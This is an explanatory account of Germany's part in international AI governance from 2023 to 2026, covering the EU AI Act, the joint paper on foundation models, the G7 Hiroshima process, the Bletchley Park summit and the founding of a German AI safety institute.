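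The Act appeared in the EU's official journal on 12 July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, according to the EDPB's *Erklärung 3/2024 zur Rolle der Datenschutzbehörden* (2024). Under the Act's timetable, the duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The year without fines resembles the observation period in the joint paper, except that the law fixed its end in advance. Bengio and several members of the European Parliament have since signed an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a centre at the University of Pavia.

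### Scholz's own part

The joint paper names three countries but is unsigned. In the Reuters report on it, Wissing and Brantner spoke for Germany, and the economy ministry explained the policy. Neither the paper nor that report mentions an instruction from the chancellor. Scholz may have helped to agree the position with Macron or with Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister. AI was on the agenda when the German and Italian governments met in Berlin on 22 November, but the paper was already public by then.

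Many outsiders treated the position as his. Davies reported that Atomium, a European organisation for science and democracy, wrote to Scholz, Macron and Meloni on 26 November, blaming their governments' "pushback" for endangering the Act. Netzwerk Autorenrechte, an alliance representing 16,500 authors and translators, expressed its "great dismay" at Germany's new stance to Scholz, Habeck and Wissing in its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*. While the coalition hesitated, the German culture and media industries sent an open letter, *AI Act* (2024), to Scholz and the relevant ministers. These letters show whom the critics held responsible, and a chancellor does answer for his government's policies, but they are not evidence that he chose this policy.

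## Germany in the Hiroshima AI Process and at Bletchley Park

Scholz was one of the leaders who started the G7's talks on AI, though his name is not on the joint paper on foundation models. The G7 is an informal group of industrial democracies made up of Germany, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States. The EU also takes part in its meetings. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and hosted the May summit in Hiroshima.

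### What the leaders asked for in May

The leaders discussed AI on 19 May over a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. According to *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of the session with extracts from the summit communiqué, they agreed that generative AI needed governance in line with G7 values. They told the responsible ministers to discuss the issue quickly, as the "Hiroshima AI Process", and to report back before the end of the year.

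In the communiqué, the leaders asked for a G7 working group that would cooperate with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body for practical AI projects. They suggested topics including copyright, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use, but not the risk of an AI system escaping human control. They also accepted that "approaches and policy instruments" might differ between members, so the EU could continue with a binding law while others did without one.

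There is no public sign that Scholz spoke about AI in Hiroshima, though he may have raised it behind closed doors. The Japanese summary attributes individual remarks only to the host, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. The German government's *G7 Summit in Japan from 19 to 21 May* (2023) quotes Scholz on Ukraine, economic dependence, raw materials from poorer countries and the Climate Club that Germany had promoted during its own presidency, but does not mention AI.

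His officials later claimed a larger role for Germany. Daniela Kluckert of the digital ministry told the Bundestag committee on 15 November that Germany itself had "angestoßen" (initiated) the Hiroshima process. The Japanese documents do not support her claim. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the leaders gave the task jointly. Three Japanese ministers had chaired the G7 digital ministers' meeting on 29 and 30 April, which produced an action plan on AI that the leaders welcomed in May. The German government's own report on the summit noted that the country holding the presidency decides the agenda.

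Japan had its own reasons to present the process as Japanese, and Germany may well have pushed for it in the preparatory talks. But Kluckert gave no date, proposal or meeting to support her claim. Maximilian Mordhorst, a deputy from her own party, the FDP, made the more modest and more believable claim in the same session that Wissing had helped to push the code of conduct forward.

### The code of conduct

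The digital ministers met again by video for an hour on 7 September. They had a new OECD report to work from, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which presented the G7 members' answers to a questionnaire about generative AI. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, summarises what the ministers agreed. They considered an international code of conduct for AI developers urgent and prepared a basic outline. They also wanted guiding principles for everybody involved with AI, not just developers, by the end of the year. They planned joint research on how to recognise disinformation made with AI.

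On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The ministers were to complete a wider policy framework, including principles for everyone else, by the end of the year. Under the code, developers should look for risks and reduce them, before and after release, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits.

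The code is voluntary. The leaders called on developers to commit to it, but their statement provides for no inspections or penalties. They promised to revise both documents when necessary, since the technology was changing fast. In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary scheme through which developers can report publicly on how they apply the code.

A voluntary code was probably the most that the G7 could have produced, because it cannot pass laws and its members disagreed about how much law AI needed. The EU, by contrast, was already negotiating a regulation with fines. Germany, France and Italy drew on the G7 principles in their joint paper less than three weeks after the code, and so recommended to a legislature an instrument designed for a group with no legislative power.

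### Who went to Bletchley Park

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park to discuss the gravest risks of "frontier AI", his government's term for the most capable general-purpose models.

Scholz did not attend the Bletchley Park summit. The fullest account of the German delegation is the federal government's *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, a January 2024 answer to deputies of the far-right AfD. According to this answer, the government chose its representatives based on responsibilities and schedules. The answer gives no specific reason for the chancellor's absence.

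Digital ministers and other guests met on the first day, 1 November, when Wissing led a German delegation of four. On the second day, when the delegation had grown to twelve, leaders or their deputies met in a small group, and Vice-Chancellor Habeck represented Scholz. The digital ministers held a parallel meeting that day, where Benjamin Brake, one of Wissing's officials, stood in for him. Daniela Brönstrup of the economy ministry had handled the preliminary talks for the summit as Germany's "sherpa", with Brake as her deputy.

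No Social Democratic minister took part. The labour and research ministries did not attend because the government did not consider the conference to be mainly about jobs or research. The British agenda included little about fears over jobs, which might have been the obvious subject for the chancellor's party.

Wissing met Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, and discussed the Hiroshima process, the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. He also met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and discussed the international governance of AI. The German government said that these conversations led to no joint measures, and that Habeck held no formal talks with foreign companies. Both firms stood to gain from the lighter rules on foundation models that Germany was soon defending in Brussels, but the German ministries had been arguing for them since August.

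### The declaration and the expert panel

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU agreed to identify the risks of frontier AI together and to build a shared scientific understanding of them. They wanted developers of powerful models to be more transparent and supported safety testing. As in the Hiroshima process, they left each country free to regulate in its own way. The AfD deputies asked whether this meant giving up on common global rules. The Bundesregierung said no and pointed to its support for a UN advisory body working on options for governing AI worldwide.

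Germany's contribution is hard to trace because the EU had negotiated the text for its members before the summit began. Tobias Bacherle, a Green deputy, asked the government what priorities it had taken into the negotiations. Kluckert pointed to the EU's role and named no German priority. When the AfD later asked whether the EU's positions at the summit had differed from Germany's, the government replied with a link to a speech by the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen.

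Germany's clearest contribution was nominating Antonio Krüger to the expert panel that Sunak's government announced at the summit. Krüger came from the DFKI, the AI research centre that Scholz had visited in 2022. The panel, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, was to support a report on the state of AI science, which the UK government presented as a way to keep policymakers up to date with a fast-moving field.

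In the committee, Joana Cotar asked whether the government had discussed Bengio's accusation about the AI Act with him at the summit. Brönstrup confirmed that she had spoken to him privately but did not say what they discussed.

### What Germany wanted from the summit

German ministers and officials wanted the summit to cover opportunities as well as risks. According to a report by the news agency DPA on Meta.mk, Habeck called AI mainly a great opportunity when he arrived, citing examples from climate protection to disease detection. He added that the EU did not mean to restrict the technology itself, which Germany was also arguing about foundation models.

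The two ministries pursued the same aim behind the scenes. Brake told the Bundestag committee that his ministry had worked hard for it before the summit. On the second day, the digital ministers held a session on opportunities, where the Germans emphasised health. Anna Christmann of the economy ministry said that Habeck had pressed for the summary of the leaders' meeting to mention opportunities at the start, and she called this a clear position of the whole government. But Brake conceded that the summit had mostly been about risks.

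Kluckert said a second aim was to find rules for AI while preventing a race to regulate. At the summit, Wissing warned more sharply against a contest for the strictest rules. International coordination can help prevent one, because a government has less to fear from its own rules if competitors adopt similar ones. Yet the EU was then closer to a comprehensive binding law than most of the other participants, as Christmann told the committee with some pride. When Mordhorst asked whether the summit would influence the AI Act, Christmann said she thought the Act was influencing the summit instead.

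The harder criticism in the committee concerned the summit's choice of risks. Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat, cited civil society groups' objection that the declaration dealt mainly with dangers far in the future and too little with present ones. Christmann partly agreed. She thought the focus on frontier AI was important because more was still to come, but said governments also had to watch the effects of current models closely and include them in international talks. She did not commit Germany to any particular measure.

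The government had no position on open-source AI, which developers publish for others to use and alter. Habeck raised the subject among the leaders, according to Brönstrup, who called open source a double-edged sword. Openness lets outsiders examine a model, but can also give attackers a way in. The scientists at the summit disagreed strongly about it. Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the committee, worried that an order the American president had issued shortly before would favour companies that keep their models closed. She also mentioned an open letter that critics had sent after the summit. Christmann said the participants had not reached a common view, and Brönstrup expected the new panel of scientists to take up the question.

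Some deputies doubted whether another summit was useful. Mordhorst thought the participants had reached only a minimal consensus. Bacherle wanted to know what each forum was for, now that Britain had added its own to the G7 and the UN's forum on internet governance. Christmann replied that the talks still complemented one another but would have to produce more concrete results. She thought the UN's advantage was that nearly every country took part.

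China attended the summit, and Marvi asked what the government thought of working more closely with Beijing on AI safety. Kluckert said that Britain alone had chosen the guests, but that she welcomed talks with all the important AI powers as long as any common rules were based on democratic values. The German delegation had held no separate talks with the Chinese.

In January 2024 the German government judged the summit a success because it had met the government's aims of exchanging views with other states and agreeing on initial common approaches to governing AI, which almost any joint declaration would have done.

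### Did Germany ask for mandatory safety tests?

The AfD deputies wrote in the preamble to their questions, citing the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, that the German government had apparently failed to win support for mandatory safety tests and that the companies had agreed to government tests only voluntarily. If this is true, Germany asked for binding obligations at Bletchley Park about two weeks before it opposed them in the joint paper.

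Germany joined the voluntary agreement on testing AI models. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes an agreement on 2 November between countries and industry leaders to work together on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Government agencies would test models before and after release. Out-Law News, a legal news service, listed Germany among the ten countries that took part, along with the EU. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, but not Aleph Alpha. The AfD's preamble treats this agreement and the Bletchley Declaration as one, but they were separate, and China signed only the declaration.

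There is little evidence of a German demand that went further. The government's answer to the AfD neither confirms nor denies it. In November, Catarina dos Santos-Wintz of the CDU/CSU asked the ministries what else they would have liked from the summit, apart from more about opportunities. Kluckert praised the talks and talked about opportunities again. An official whose government had just lost an argument over mandatory tests would have had reason to mention it, especially to a committee that was asking about safety.

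In the same session, Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left party asked whether the government still opposed having outside experts test high-risk AI systems before they went on sale, now that it had accepted the risks described in the declaration. Christmann said it did. She called this the basic principle of the AI Act and saw no need to change it.

Her answer does not quite rule out the newspaper's report. A test can be compulsory even if the developer carries it out, and the AI Act already required firms to assess high-risk systems before selling them. A German minister who called for mandatory tests might have meant tests like these, which would fit the government's preference for regulating applications. A demand for compulsory tests of the frontier models themselves would be much harder to reconcile with the joint paper. National security might justify government tests of a few exceptionally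 powerful models, whatever the rules for other models, but the German ministries did not argue this in their papers. Without firmer evidence, the reported demand should not count as German policy.

### Why there was no German safety institute

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The UK government wanted its institute to give the state its own ability to test models and research AI safety. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked the digital committee whether Germany planned something similar, or had an existing body that could do the work. Kluckert said that the government had no further information about the two institutes and planned nothing of the kind, but she did not explain why.

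In its written answer two months later, the Bundesregierung came closer to giving a reason. It said it was monitoring the British and American plans but pursuing its own approach of regulating and supervising AI within the EU through the AI Act. This made some sense for a member state, because if the largest models were supervised in Brussels, where the AI Act was about to create an AI Office, 27 countries would not each have to hire from the same small pool of experts.

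But a law does not provide people who can examine a model, and a safety institute does not need regulatory powers. Germany had also just joined an arrangement in which government agencies were to test new models. It might have left this work to the EU, which was also a party, or to its own cybersecurity agency, the BSI, but the government mentioned neither in its answer.

Germany later reversed this decision. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), it committed itself to supporting such institutes in a statement at the 2024 follow-up summit in Seoul. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, led by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to found a German one (Die Zeit, *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The institute officially started work in Berlin on 31 August (Rhein-Zeitung,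 *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026), initially drawing on the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. It has no regulatory powers.
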